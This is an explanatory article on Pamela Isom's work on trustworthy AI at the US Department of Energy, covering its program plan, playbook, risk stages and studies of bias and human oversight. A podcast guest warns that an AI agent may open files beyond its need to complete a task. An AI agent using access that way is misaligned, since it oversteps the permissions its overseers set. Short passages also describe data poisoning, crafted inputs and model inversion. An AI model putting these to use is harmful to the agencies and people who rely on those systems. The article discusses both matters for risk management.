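# Pamela Isom on trustworthy and responsible AI in the US federal government

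## Pamela Isom's federal career and the record of what she has said

Pamela K. Isom is a technology executive and consultant who ran the Artificial Intelligence and Technology Office (AITO) of the US Department of Energy (DOE) in 2021 and 2022. The office coordinated work on artificial intelligence (AI) across the department, whose responsibilities range from nuclear security to the electricity grid. In that job, and later as a consultant and podcast host, Isom argued for what she usually calls "responsible and trustworthy AI", meaning AI that is fair, safe, secure and accurate, and for which people are accountable. She wants agencies to manage the risks of an AI system from purchase to retirement, keep people of varied backgrounds involved in checking it, have people outside the project test it, and train their staff. She also believes that agencies that do this will find AI easier to adopt.

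### Career

Isom first encountered AI as a programmer. In CyberArk's podcast interview *Red teaming AI governance* (2026), she recalled learning OPS5, a language for writing expert systems, which reach conclusions by applying hand-written rules. She later worked at IBM, and was there when the company released Watson, its question-answering system. She spent much of her time rescuing troubled projects, and she dates her interest in trust and governance to those years. *Pamela K. Isom*, a biography from the American Security Project, a Washington think tank, lists senior posts at Dell, IBM and Hewlett Packard Enterprise between 1990 and 2014.

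She entered government in 2015, at the Patent and Trademark Office. She led the development of the systems that handle patents and trademarks there, according to her official U.S. Department of Energy biography. Her degrees are in business administration and information systems management. She had built and repaired large computer systems before she came to AI ethics, and her advice tends to be about process.

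In July 2018 she became DOE's deputy chief information officer for architecture, engineering, technology and innovation. A profile in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Women @ Energy* (2019) describes her as chief data officer as well. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Congratulations to Pam Isom, AITO Acting Director* (2021), she became acting director of AITO in April 2021 and at first kept her job as deputy. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Welcome Mrs. Pamela K. Isom as the new Director* (2021) announced her permanent appointment that August. The American Security Project's biography lists the directorship under the dates for her whole time at DOE, 2018 to 2022, which makes her tenure at AITO look more than twice as long as it was.

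She stepped down on 9 September 2022, as a DOE spokesperson confirmed to MeriTalk, a federal technology trade outlet. The department had not announced a successor. She had led the office for about 17 months and left less than three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so everything she said as director concerns an earlier generation of AI. In the later CyberArk interview, she said she had expected AI to take off, but not the way generative AI did. She had thought organisations would adopt it more strategically, but instead saw them "just grabbing it" to keep up with others.

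Isom then founded IsAdvice & Consulting, which advises organisations on AI governance. According to the American Security Project, she also teaches at the training centres of the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and leads a DOE-supported research project on AI-run microgrids (small local power networks). In 2025 her company joined a Navy-led exercise to test AI systems, where she worked on the red team, which attacks a system to find its flaws, and the purple team, which combines attack and defence.

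### AITO and its 2021 plan

DOE set up AITO in September 2019, under Secretary Rick Perry, to bring together AI efforts scattered across the department. ASME's *Department of Energy Announces New Artificial Intelligence and Technology Office* described it as the "lynchpin" of that work. ExecutiveGov's *Cheryl Ingstad Takes Oath to Lead DOE AI Office* (2020) reported that AITO's first director, Cheryl Ingstad, came from the manufacturer 3M. Isom took over while the office was still new and refocused it on trustworthy and responsible AI.

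The U.S. Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence & Technology Office FY21/22 Program Plan and FY23 Forecast* (2021), which Isom signed on 6 July 2021, set out a vision of making DOE the government's lead agency in the civilian use of AI by speeding up research, development, delivery and application. Nine months later, in The Business of Government's *Insights from Pamela Isom, Director, Artificial Intelligence and Technology Office* (2022), she described the mission as making DOE a world-leading AI enterprise by speeding up the adoption of *responsible and trustworthy* AI, and added that she liked to emphasise those words.

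The plan covers July 2021 to September 2022, almost exactly her time as director. It has five goals.

1. **Responsible and trustworthy AI.** AITO would improve its database of DOE's AI projects, publish a playbook of AI risks for DOE and other agencies, run challenges to draw attention to trustworthy AI, and write guidelines for protecting chatbots and other conversational systems from attack.
2. **A department-wide AI strategy.** This meant taking stock of what DOE had and planned, then deciding where to invest. One of the questions for the strategy was whether AI could help with problems for which no data sets exist, with explosives and nuclear matters among the examples.
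3. **An AI council.** Its members would have authority to decide for DOE's program offices, the units that run its missions, and would act as "AI translators" between business and technical staff.
4. **Partnerships.** AITO would take part in international AI councils and work with allies such as the G-7 countries.
5. **Workforce education and training.** The plan covered leaders as well as practitioners, and gave thought to regions and groups with little access to AI education or jobs.

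AITO's role was to advise, advocate and coordinate. The program offices kept their power to decide, so the plan needed a council whose members could commit them. The plan attaches no budget or measure of success to any of the activities, so a reader can check whether AITO produced a given document or event but not whether it did any good. On the second goal, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) shows that the department has such a strategy, but it came three years after Isom left, under another administration, and is little evidence of what her work achieved.

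### Executive Order 13960

The first goal ties AITO's work to the White House's *Executive Order 13960* (2020), which President Donald Trump signed on 3 December 2020, near the end of his first term. The order sets nine principles for civilian agencies. In plain words, an agency should make sure that its use of AI is:

1. **Lawful.** It respects the Constitution and the law, including the law on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties.
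2. **Purposeful.** The benefits significantly outweigh the risks, and the agency can assess and manage those risks.
3. **Accurate and effective.** The agency uses a system for the kind of task its makers trained it for, and it works reliably there.
4. **Safe and secure.** The system withstands manipulation and attack.
5. **Understandable.** Experts and users can make adequate sense of how it works and what it produces.
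6. **Responsible and traceable.** People have clearly defined roles, and the agency documents the system's design, inputs and outputs as far as it can.
7. **Regularly monitored.** The agency keeps testing the system and can switch it off if it goes wrong.
8. **Transparent.** The agency tells Congress and the public about its use of AI, within the limits of privacy and secrecy.
9. **Accountable.** The agency enforces safeguards, audits whether staff follow them, and trains the people who build, buy and use AI.

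Agencies also had to inventory their AI uses every year, excluding classified and sensitive ones, and publish the inventory where practicable. Within 120 days of finishing an inventory, an agency had to plan either to bring each non-conforming system into compliance or to retire it. Each agency also had to name an official responsible for carrying out the principles. The CyberArk host introduced Isom as a former responsible AI official for DOE, so she was probably speaking about duties that had partly been hers.

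The nine principles omit two things that matter a great deal to Isom. They do not mention bias or fairness, beyond the general duty to respect civil rights. Agencies must test and audit, but they do not have to use testers from outside the project. Her call for varied reviewers and independent testing went further than the order.

The order exempts AI in national security systems and AI research and development, although its principles "should inform" research aimed at future government use. These exemptions are also unusually important for DOE because it runs 17 national laboratories and has a nuclear security mission. A good part of its AI therefore falls outside the order's binding scope, and an official who wanted the same standards in the laboratories had to rely on persuasion.

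Executive Order 13960 appears to remain in force in late 2026. It is separate from President Joe Biden's AI order of October 2023, which Trump revoked on his return to office, as MeriTalk's *Trump Ends Biden-Era AI Executive Order* reported. Trump's order of July 2025, the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, expressly builds on 13960. Congress has also directed the Office of Management and Budget, in a provision of the US Code reproduced by CustomsMobile, to consider Executive Order 13960's principles when it writes AI guidance for agencies.

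The order has survived partly because "trustworthy" is broad enough to fit different policy goals. Isom's office cited it in a plan that also listed equity and energy justice among the department's aims. Four years later, the White House cited it to keep agencies from buying models that put "ideological agendas" ahead of accuracy.

### The NIST framework

The other document that recurs in Isom's talks is the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Congress called for it in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Governing covers the policies and responsibilities of the whole organisation. The other three apply to particular systems. Staff identify the setting in which a system operates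 and what could go wrong, assess those risks, and then act on them.

NIST published version 1.0 of its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) on 26 January 2023, according to arc42's *NIST AI RMF*. Isom had left DOE four months earlier, so her remarks about the framework as director concern a document still in preparation. For instance, MeriTalk's *DoE Director on Agency's Plan to Advance Trustworthy AI* reported in 2021 that DOE planned to align its own playbook with the framework's principles. NIST later issued a companion called the AI RMF Playbook, which is a different document from DOE's playbook.

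The framework was still current in summer 2026, when GovCIO Media's *Building AI Guardrails*, a sponsored guide for federal managers, described it as voluntary guidance.

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies kept saying "AI". DOE mostly complied. The U.S. Department of Energy's *What is Super Intelligence?* uses the new term for the same broad class of systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions, and has a section headed "Responsible SI". That section covers attacks, test facilities, privacy and the assessment of models, but not fairness, which Isom put near the centre.

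### What the record can show

Most of the texts in which Isom speaks as director date from between October 2021 and April 2022. The fullest is the Business of Government interview of 12 April 2022, in which she described her office, the stages of an AI system's life, risk and ethics. It is good evidence of the positions she wanted to put before the public, but less reliable for her exact words, since the published text is an edited excerpt "complemented with additional research". In the published version, the host, Michael Keegan, never asks what her proposals would cost or where they had failed. Federal News Network separately lists the broadcast of the same conversation.

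Reports of her talks are much less detailed. MeriTalk covered her appearance at the AI World online summit on 18 October 2021, and its *DoE Training Policies Prioritize Moral Compass in AI Work* covered a talk on 17 February 2022. The trade outlet FedScoop reported on a panel she joined in April 2022. Such reports can leave out a lot. Datafloq had advertised the February talk as a 90-minute session on "strategic coordination, planning and customer service excellence", with AI ethics as one topic among several. MeriTalk's reporter kept only a handful of quotations, nearly all about ethics, so the report gives the impression that ethics was her main subject.

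The February talk and the April interview repeat the same prepared lines, so they don't amount to two separate pieces of evidence. Both contain, word for word, her warning that "unethical AI can lead to an erosion in public trust". Both also include her line that the only moral compass in AI is its developer's, though the April version adds "interdisciplinary teams and data". Either she or an editor may have made that change.

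It is hard to tell an official's own views from her department's when she speaks in public, but Isom sometimes marked the difference. In October 2021 she said that, "in my opinion", the government did not use AI enough in cybersecurity. In the April interview she spoke of "a passion for equity" and put responsible AI at the centre of her "personal attention". *Building Trust in AI To Ensure Equitable Solutions* (Van Zandt, 2022), a DOE laboratory's article about a workshop that AITO had backed, also reports her worry that careless use of AI could harm communities. Equity was administration policy at the time, so her saying this in office proves little, but the first-person phrasing suggests that she meant it. Where MeriTalk's reporter wrote that DOE "is ensuring" or "has established" something, this is the department's account of itself and does not prove that the practice existed.

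The program plan shows what AITO committed to do, but it is an even weaker guide to her own opinions. Although she signed it, her staff revised it that August with contributions from the program offices and comments from the White House's National AI Initiative Office.

Her later statements are freer but have their own bias. By the time of the CyberArk interview of January 2026, the longest recent text in her own voice, she no longer represented a department and had a business to promote. After explaining that organisations must decide which tests they need, she added, "That's where experts like me come in." She also judged the AI Advancement Council, DOE's senior oversight body for AI, a success, though she had founded it herself. She did not bring up equity. This may reflect a change in the political climate or in her views, but it is weak evidence of either because CyberArk sells security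 products and its host asked mainly about security.

Transcripts of Isom's own podcast, *AI or Not*, are by far the largest body of text, running from 2024 and covering 65 episodes by August 2026. They are also the easiest to misuse, because Isom mostly asks the questions. *Dr Kelly Rose and Pamela Isom* opens with a disclaimer that guests' views may not be the host's. Only Isom's own assertions on the podcast, not her friendly questions to guests, count as evidence of what she thinks. Rose, a scientist at DOE's National Energy Technology Laboratory who worked with Isom, also gave the interview in GovernmentCIO Media's *How this Energy Lab is Unlocking the 'Big Picture' with Responsible AI*. It covers similar ground, and a reader could at a glance mistake it for a statement of Isom's position.

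## Risk management as a way to adopt AI

Isom's office existed to speed up DOE's use of AI, yet she spent much of her time in public talking about risk. She saw no conflict between the two. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Organisations already rely on AI for decisions in which mistakes are costly.
2. When these systems fail or treat people unethically, the public loses trust and adoption slows.
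3. Agencies can foresee many of these problems, and prevent or limit them.
4. An agency that manages risk well can therefore use more AI.

She never set it out in this form, and the steps come from different sources. Her office's slides from October 2021, the Department of Energy's *Cybersecurity Awareness*, name energy, finance, healthcare and defence as areas "with little room for failure". The second step comes from her April 2022 interview with The Business of Government, where, after warning about public trust, she added that unethical AI can lead to "the slow progress and adoption of AI". In the same interview she described her approach as preventing as much as possible, then applying mitigations throughout a system's life.

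The argument depends heavily on the second step. If public distrust is not what keeps agencies from using AI, earning trust will not get them to use much more of it. Isom gave no example of a federal project that distrust had stopped. The argument also holds only if managing risk takes less time than the failures it prevents would, and while in office she did not discuss how much time it takes.

She thought using too little AI was dangerous. When she complained about the government's cybersecurity in October 2021, she added that adversaries do use AI, MeriTalk reported. She said AI can watch a network continuously and spot activity that human teams miss. She expected it to become necessary as agencies moved to "zero trust" security, in which a network keeps checking users and devices even after letting them in.

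Her critics could also use this complaint, because if attackers are already using AI, every month an agency spends reviewing a defensive tool leaves it exposed for longer. Three years later, DOE was still moving carefully. Federal News Network's *Energy prioritizes information sharing, AI for federated enterprise cybersecurity* (2024) reported that two department officials described their approach to AI in cybersecurity as cautious.

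### The four stages of an AI system's life

Isom divides a system's life into four stages and wants agencies to look for risks in all of them. For each stage, the table pairs her account from the 2022 interview with questions from her office's slides.

| Stage | What the agency should do | Questions to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | Understand the hardware, software and other components | Who produced the processors? Where was the firmware made? Could someone have compromised them? |
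| Data acquisition | Establish where the data came from and who has handled it | Did the agency buy the data? Who compiled and labelled it? |
| Deployment | Get the model to the right destination securely | Does the agency know which systems it has deployed, and does it protect them? |
| Monitoring | Compare performance with what the agency intended, and watch for harm and attacks | Are the outputs accurate, reliable and unbiased? Who has access to them? |

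The slides have a fifth stage, model development, between data and deployment. It covers who trained the model, whether anyone could have subverted the training, and where the test data came from. In the interview, Isom included this in data acquisition, saying that data and algorithms together make a model. The slides' version is more useful to an agency that buys its AI, because the vendor trained the model out of the agency's sight.

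Attacks can come at any stage. The slides define adversarial AI as malicious techniques that "deceive, degrade, or invert" machine learning models. An attacker might poison the training data, for instance by slipping in mislabelled examples that teach an intrusion detector to ignore one kind of intrusion. Another might leave the training alone and craft an input that fools the finished model. In an inversion attack, someone uses a model's outputs to work out what was in its training data. (Officials also use "adversarial AI" for attacks carried out *with* AI. Ann Dunkin, then DOE's chief information officer, used it that way in a speech covered in GovCon Wire's *DOE CIO Ann Dunkin on Department’s Approach to AI Challenges*.)

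The slides contrast these attacks with conventional hacking, which usually exploits a coding mistake that a programmer can patch. Adversarial attacks exploit the way a model learns from data, so there may be nothing to patch, and a new attack can still succeed a year after a system passed its tests at launch. Isom therefore has good reason to insist that her staff "stay close to the models after they are deployed".

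### How the playbook works

Isom's office created the AI Risk Management Playbook to give project teams a practical way to manage AI risks. It is a searchable list of risks, each with a definition and suggested mitigations. Users can filter it by lifecycle stage, type of risk, or the nine principles of Executive Order 13960. The slides also list filters for project roles and keywords. For example, a manager about to buy a data set could look up only the risks for that stage.

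In October 2021 only DOE staff could use the playbook. In March 2022 Isom said that it wasn't ready for the public and would come out in fiscal year 2023, according to MeriTalk's *DoE to Release AI Risk Management Playbook in FY2023*. She named NIST, the Defense Department and NASA among the agencies helping with it. *DOE Unveils Playbook for Building Risk Management Into AI Use, Development* (Cooper, 2022) reported that the external version appeared in mid-August 2022. That was about six weeks before the fiscal year began and less than a month before Isom left. She said that the playbook would complement existing frameworks rather than replace them, and promised public town halls and a further release with more functions.

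A long table in Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Scientific Artifacts* is almost certainly all or most of the playbook's text, since it refers to "the AIRMP" and to DOE's privacy order. The table covers the decision whether to use AI at all, which the four stages leave out because they start with a system's components. Under the first entry, on mismatches between a model and the problem it is meant to solve, teams should find out whether AI is "the most effective way to address the problem".

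Much of the vocabulary comes from banking. Many entries refer to "model risk management", which banks developed for their financial models, and one recommends a set of questions published by the Bank of England. Some of the warnings concern lost revenue, which is rarely a federal agency's main worry. The table also predates the boom in generative AI and has no entry for hallucination, the tendency of language models to make up plausible falsehoods.

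### A model that falls ten points short

As an example of the playbook in use, Isom described a team that wants a model to be 90% accurate but gets only 80%. "Something is wrong there," she said, according to Desmond in *Advance Trustworthy AI and ML, and Identify Best Practices for Scaling AI*, and the playbook would help the team investigate. Over 10,000 cases, the model would make 2,000 errors instead of 1,000.

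She did not say which entries the team should consult, but several in the Oak Ridge table apply. One, on missing business drivers, advises teams to define success at the outset as a "metric to beat". Applying it here would mean asking how the 90% target was chosen and how accurate the staff who now do the job are. If they get 75% of cases right, the model is already an improvement and the target may have been arbitrary, but if they get 95% right, even a model that hit its target would be a step backwards.

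Accuracy may also be the wrong measure. Suppose the model sorts files into harmless and malicious, and 80% are harmless. If it labels every file harmless, it is 80% accurate but catches no malicious files. The entries on imbalanced data and performance assessment are both relevant here. According to the second, a poorly chosen metric undermines the whole validation.

If the measure is sound, the team can compare the model's results on its training data and on new data. Scores of 99% on the training data and 80% on the new data point to overfitting, which means the model has learned quirks of its training examples that don't carry over. If both scores are around 80%, the model may be too simple for the task. Isom warned of another possibility, that an agency can have "tons and tons of data" that doesn't represent the cases it will face.

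Finally, the model may have reached 90% when it was new but declined since, because conditions no longer match the data it learned from. The entry on model instability covers this drift. Under another entry, teams should set performance limits in advance and switch to an older model if the current one crosses them.

The playbook is better at raising these questions than at answering them. Its advice on overfitting is to write standards for preventing it, make developers aware of it and keep assessing it. A separate entry does recommend cross-validation, a standard way of testing a model on data held back from training. An experienced data scientist would learn little from this, but a manager deciding whether to accept the 80% model might learn a good deal. Isom, who had spent years rescuing troubled projects, probably had that manager in mind.

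### What the playbook emphasises

Stanford Law School's *Prioritizing AI Risk Analysis through DOE’s AI Risk Management Playbook* counted 138 risks in the playbook and sorted them by the principle assigned to each.

| Principle | Risks |
|---|---|
| Accurate, reliable and effective | 46 |
| Safe, secure and resilient | 25 |
| Lawful and respectful of the nation's values | 15 |
| Accountable | 14 |
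| Purposeful and performance-driven | 11 |
| Regularly monitored | 8 |
| Responsible and traceable | 8 |
| Understandable | 6 |
| Transparent | 5 |

Accuracy and security together make up 71 of the 138 items on the list, or about half. This partly fits Isom's talks, in which she asked for precision and spent a lot of time on attacks. Monitoring, which she kept returning to, looks badly neglected by comparison, at only 6% of the list.

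According to the Stanford post, a principle with few risks isn't necessarily less important, but the totals do show how DOE thinks about AI risk. The totals are only a rough guide to that thinking. At least ten entries in the Oak Ridge table deal with systems already in use, on matters such as fallback plans, issue logs and the schedule for performance reports. If the Stanford count covers the same entries, the playbook must list some of them under other principles. The table also lists several risks twice, including adversarial attacks, which may inflate the total for security. Bias, a favourite subject of Isom's, has no principle of its own, so a count by principle cannot show how much attention it gets.

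### Does managing risk speed up adoption?

The opposing view is that reviews and compliance rules keep officials from using helpful tools. When a tool arrives a year late, the agency loses a year of benefits. Reviewers also have an incentive to delay approval, since they may take the blame for approving a harmful system but seldom for holding up a good one. And AI products change so quickly that a version may be out of date by the time it clears review.

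DOE's own account of what holds it back gives this view considerable support. According to the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan* (2025), staff cannot use advanced AI tools from the leading cloud companies because many of the services are still waiting for authorisation under FedRAMP, the government's security approval programme for cloud products. Even after a service is authorised, the department's own security practices further delay developers' access to it. The government versions of these clouds also lack features that commercial customers get.

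FedRAMP is a safeguard of the kind Isom wanted, with a sound reason behind it, and it slows adoption. In her first stage, agencies examine the security of everything they acquire, and FedRAMP is the government's main way of doing that for cloud software. According to the plan, the authorisation is necessary to protect confidential information. A defender of Isom could partly answer this by replying that FedRAMP isn't what she was promoting, since it deals with the security of a cloud service and reveals little about whether a model is accurate or suits its purpose.

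Other barriers in the plan support her argument. DOE's data is fragmented and of uneven quality, and its systems don't exchange data well enough to support AI. An agency that had done what she asks at the data stage, and knew where its data came from and what condition it was in, would have less of this problem. The plan also lists a shortage of specialised processors, which has little bearing on her argument.

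The plan does not list public distrust as a barrier. Its section on fostering public trust is about identifying high-impact systems and applying safeguards to them. This is one department's view of itself, and officials notice a missing tool sooner than they notice a wary public. Still, the omission is awkward for Isom, because her argument rests on distrust being a barrier to AI and the plan comes from her own former department.

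The plan also suggests that the playbook never became routine. Three years after its public release, DOE was still planning to develop "a standardized procedure" for analysing AI tools. The department named NIST's playbook as a source of principles to adopt but did not mention its own.

The Department of Energy (DOE) has responded to the delays by moving decisions closer to the people who use AI. Under a DOE policy, leaders are to let officials at the "lowest appropriate level" assess and accept risks to speed up the deployment of generative AI, although FedRAMP still applies. Another DOE document, from December 2025, requires users to check a model's output in proportion to the risks and the intended use. Isom's argument is much more plausible if checks are scaled to risk in this way. The playbook includes some of this scaling, such as a five-level risk rating and advice to match the rigour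 of a review to the risk. Without it, the critics would be right about a team that worked through all 138 risks for a chatbot that books meeting rooms.

Isom later said in *Chad Ratashak and Pamela Isom*, a 2026 episode of her podcast AI or Not, that she doesn't like using AI to summarise meetings because it leaves out things she considers important. By the time she has corrected the summary, "you might as well have just done it yourself." In her own work, careful checking sometimes leads to less use of AI. That seems a good outcome, but it means the case for risk management can't depend on how much AI an agency ends up using.

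In the same episode, Isom made what may be a better argument for her position than public trust. She was discussing "shadow AI", the use of AI tools that an organisation hasn't approved. She suggested that people turn to it, perhaps on a personal device, when they need information quickly and feel that their employer doesn't endorse AI. She would rather support the use of AI with training, explain any restrictions, and tell staff where they *can* use it. On this account, if an organisation bans AI or reviews it endlessly, people still use it, but nobody manages the risk. She drew on her experience with clients and gave no figures, but her reasoning doesn't depend on what the public thinks of AI.

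### AI agents and bundled AI

Her guest in that episode, the consultant Chad Ratashak, argued that an organisation with no AI policy is probably using AI anyway, because vendors have added it to office software, search engines and video calls. Isom agreed. She said organisations have long kept inventories of laptops, servers and databases, but now they also have AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and assistants that write code. She asked Ratashak, "How do we deal with that?"

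Bundled AI is a problem for her four stages, which start with the supply chain. When a vendor adds an assistant to a program that an agency bought years ago, the new AI system goes straight into use, and the agency may never have examined its components or data. The agency would have to repeat the first stage with every significant update. The Oak Ridge table covers part of this problem: it lists the risk of AI components embedded in a department's processes without the risk managers' knowledge, and recommends a search for "hidden and shadow AI".

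AI agents worsen an older security problem, that of people and accounts keeping access they no longer need. In *James Imanian and Pamela Isom*, an episode of AI or Not that Isom released on 21 April 2026, she said she sometimes raises a person's access rights for a task and then has to remember to lower them again, which is "so easy to forget". When an employee leaves, disabling the account is only part of the job. "And then we add agents on top of that," she said. Imanian warned that an agent may open files a human colleague would know to leave alone if doing so helps it finish its task. He also cited a study by his employer, CyberArk, which found more than 80 machine identities, such as the accounts that programs use to reach one another, for every human one. CyberArk sells products that manage such accounts, and Isom works with the company, so neither speaker is disinterested. The basic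 advice, to keep the gap between the permissions people hold and those they use as small as possible, is still sound and already appears in the Oak Ridge table.

Isom concluded that agents call for new governance playbooks. Agents will also require a faster way to find out what is running. DOE compiles its inventory of AI uses mainly by asking its offices once a year. It accepts reports between requests and says it will develop further processes for them, but those reports depend on someone noticing that the software has changed.

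## Bias, fairness and human oversight

An inventory lists the AI systems an agency runs but doesn't show whether they treat people fairly. On fairness, Isom looked first at the people who build the systems. She told The Business of Government in April 2022 that an AI system has no self-awareness and can distinguish right from wrong only when its data carries those labels. In her view, the system's moral compass therefore depends on its developers, the teams around them and the data.

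### Where bias comes from

To build a model that helps a bank decide on loans, developers gather old applications and label each one. If the label records whether the borrower repaid, the model learns to predict repayment. If it instead records whether a loan officer approved the application, the model learns to imitate loan officers, including any who turned down good applicants from certain neighbourhoods. The software handles both labels the same way, so the developers' choice of label matters a great deal.

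Isom's remark fits models like this one, which sort cases into categories. It fits large language models (LLMs) less well because they learn mostly by predicting text that nobody has marked right or wrong, although developers then train them further on people's judgements of their answers. The remark also leaves out the buyer's role. When an agency buys a model, the developers work for a vendor, and the agency's staff decide where to use it and what to do with its output. Those decisions can be unfair even if the model is sound.

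The other source of bias Isom identifies is the data. She warned her staff that a huge data set may still be unrepresentative, and she wanted communities "properly represented" in the data a model learns from. Sampling communities in proportion to their population may not achieve this. If a community makes up 2% of the population, a proportional sample of 10,000 records contains only 200 from it, which may be too few for the model to learn much. Developers would then have to collect extra records from that community.

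Other people who work on federal AI explain bias differently. GovCIO Media & Research's *Federal Leaders Are Shifting From ‘Mitigating’ to ‘Managing’ AI Bias* (2026) reported on a panel with three of them. Arun Vemury, who works on biometric systems at the Department of Homeland Security, ties bias to error rates. "If you make no errors, there really is no bias," he said, and he recommended constant testing. Tommy Gardner, chief technology officer of the vendor HP Federal, said that the algorithms are only mathematics and that bias comes from how people select data. Kevin Byrne of Idaho National Laboratory, a DOE lab, sees bias as the application of values. He considers it always present, so he prefers the term "managing" to "mitigating".

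Vemury's view works well for biometrics, where two photographs either show the same person or don't. Even there, a low overall error rate can hide a high error rate for one group. Suppose a system fails 1% of 900 users from one group and 11% of 100 users from another. It makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases, so its makers can advertise 98% accuracy, although it fails the second group eleven times as often. Error rates are a bigger problem with loans, because a model that perfectly reproduced the decisions of biased loan officers would have an error rate of zero.

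Gardner is closer to Isom, but he leaves out choices developers make after they have the data, such as what the model should predict and which facts about a person it may use. Byrne's position is closest to hers, but it leaves an agency to decide whose values to apply, a question Isom answered.

### Varied reviewers and wider access

Isom's main remedy for bias was to have a "diverse set of individuals" either take part at the start or validate the results. She called this "human in the loop" and described it as "one of the best ways to prevent bias". She also wanted systems checked for bias throughout their lives, and MeriTalk reported her saying that DOE could "proactively detect, assess, and mitigate" bias.

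Isom uses "human in the loop" more broadly than most people, who mean someone who takes part in a system's decisions as it runs. Her usage covers two quite different jobs. A tenant who points out that a team's data leaves out renters may change the model for everyone, while an official who approves or rejects the model's recommendations can correct only the mistakes they notice in the cases they review.

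On her podcast, Isom told Kelly Rose of the National Energy Technology Laboratory that she works with community leaders, some of whom fear AI, and that communities want to be involved so that the tools meet their needs. They might "become a part of the test teams, I'm not sure," she said. She asked whether underserved communities could use the laboratory's supercomputer. Rose replied that it is behind a firewall, but that the public can use data and tools on EDX, the laboratory's online platform.

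Isom wanted AI to avoid discrimination and also to be a "force multiplier for equity". In DOE's own field, for example, she wanted it to "fuel distributed energy fairness and not widen equity gaps". In her February 2022 talk, she listed energy distribution and banking among the areas where AI increasingly informs high-impact decisions.

Equity in this sense requires more than an unbiased model. Suppose a state wants to predict which households would install solar panels if offered a subsidy. An accurate model would probably pick out well-off homeowners, and a subsidy aimed at them would widen the gap between rich and poor. More testing wouldn't fix this, because the model is already accurate. Officials would have to give it a different goal, such as finding the households whose bills would fall most relative to their income. Choosing the goal means deciding who should benefit from public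 money, and people who agree about the model's accuracy can still disagree about that.

### Does a human in the loop prevent bias?

The best-known objection to relying on human oversight is automation bias, the tendency of people to follow a computer's advice even when it is wrong. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022), the scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that people generally cannot do the checking these policies expect of them, and that the policies give agencies a false sense of security about faulty algorithms. He wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that their proposed form of human oversight works, and submit both to public review before adoption. The first version of his paper came out seven months before the interview in which Isom praised the human in the loop.

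Later experiments support much of this. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) recruited 528 people online and gave them résumés for 16 occupations. For each job, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Four were similarly qualified, two of them white men and two Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and the fifth was clearly unsuitable. Some participants' choices came with recommendations from a simulated AI whose racial bias the researchers controlled.

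Without AI, participants chose a white majority for high-status jobs 49% of the time. The figure rose to 90% when the AI recommended only the white candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only the non-white candidates. When the AI had a milder bias, recommending white candidates 74% of the time, people preferred them 75% of the time. Hiring experience, familiarity with AI and beliefs about race and status made no significant difference. Some of the advice influenced even people who rated it as poor.

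The experiment's design probably makes people look more gullible than they are, because the four serious candidates were about equally good and a participant lost nothing by letting the AI break the tie. But real reviewers also face close decisions, and the experiment shows why they may miss a bias. An AI's preference for two qualified white men for one job doesn't look wrong on its own. The pattern appears only over many decisions, so a reviewer who handles cases one at a time never sees it.

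In Europe, professionals resisted the AI more but did not become much fairer. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources or banking professionals in Italy and Germany. In 2023, each chose between two applicants for a job or a loan, in 12 such pairs, and their pay depended partly on how well a chosen applicant had done in an earlier task. About a third had no AI. Another third had a "generic" model that used gender and nationality and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The rest had a "fair" model from which the researchers had removed both.

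The researchers warned users of the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but these users followed it as readily as others followed the fair model. Neither group followed its model closely. Even when one applicant had a much better grade, participants chose that person only about 55% of the time. The models still affected gender bias. People deciding alone favoured women, those with the generic model discriminated against women, and those with the fair model showed no gender bias. The fair model did not remove bias by nationality.

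The participants ignored much of the AI's advice but still did not prevent the discrimination. Gaudeul and colleagues call this disregard for the advice algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. In interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own idea of fairness, and they asked for guidance on when to overrule the AI.

The most encouraging evidence for Isom comes from *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026), which studied 58,765 searches for job candidates by recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. For each job, an AI tool offered 100 candidates. Recruiters could look at the list and then search for more people themselves, or skip the list. Kaya and Bogers divided a woman's chance of selection by a man's, so 1 means parity and lower figures mean that women are under-represented.

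| Who chose the candidates | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|
| AI alone, if Jobindex had contacted its top picks unchecked | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who looked at the list, all their choices | 0.854 |
| The same recruiters, choices from the AI's list | 0.791 |
| The same recruiters, choices from their own later searches | 0.876 |

Human review made the AI's selections considerably fairer, and recruiters who used both the list and their own searches did best. But the comparison wasn't randomised. Recruiters chose when to consult the list, partly based on how hard the job looked and its industry, so the difference between 0.813 and 0.854 may come from differences in the jobs. The ratios also compare women and men across the whole database, whether or not they suited the job, so some of the gender gap may reflect which posts companies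 wanted to fill. That can't explain all of it, since recruiters also over-represented men within 85% of job categories.

Unlike Wilson's participants, the Danish recruiters were professionals and could search for people the AI had missed. An official who can only press "approve" or "reject" is in a weaker position. Agencies that adopt Isom's advice should probably pay more attention to what the human reviewer can do than to whether the process includes one.

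None of the three studies compared a varied group of reviewers with a uniform one, so they don't directly test her claim about diversity. The European study gives some indirect support, because German participants tended to prefer German applicants and Italian participants tended to prefer Italian ones. In a mixed group, these preferences might cancel out over many cases, but each applicant's result would still depend on who reviewed them unless several people judged every case. Variety is less useful against bias from the AI, which influences all the reviewers in the same direction. Wilson and colleagues' finding that people's own beliefs about race hardly mattered suggests that this influence can be strong.

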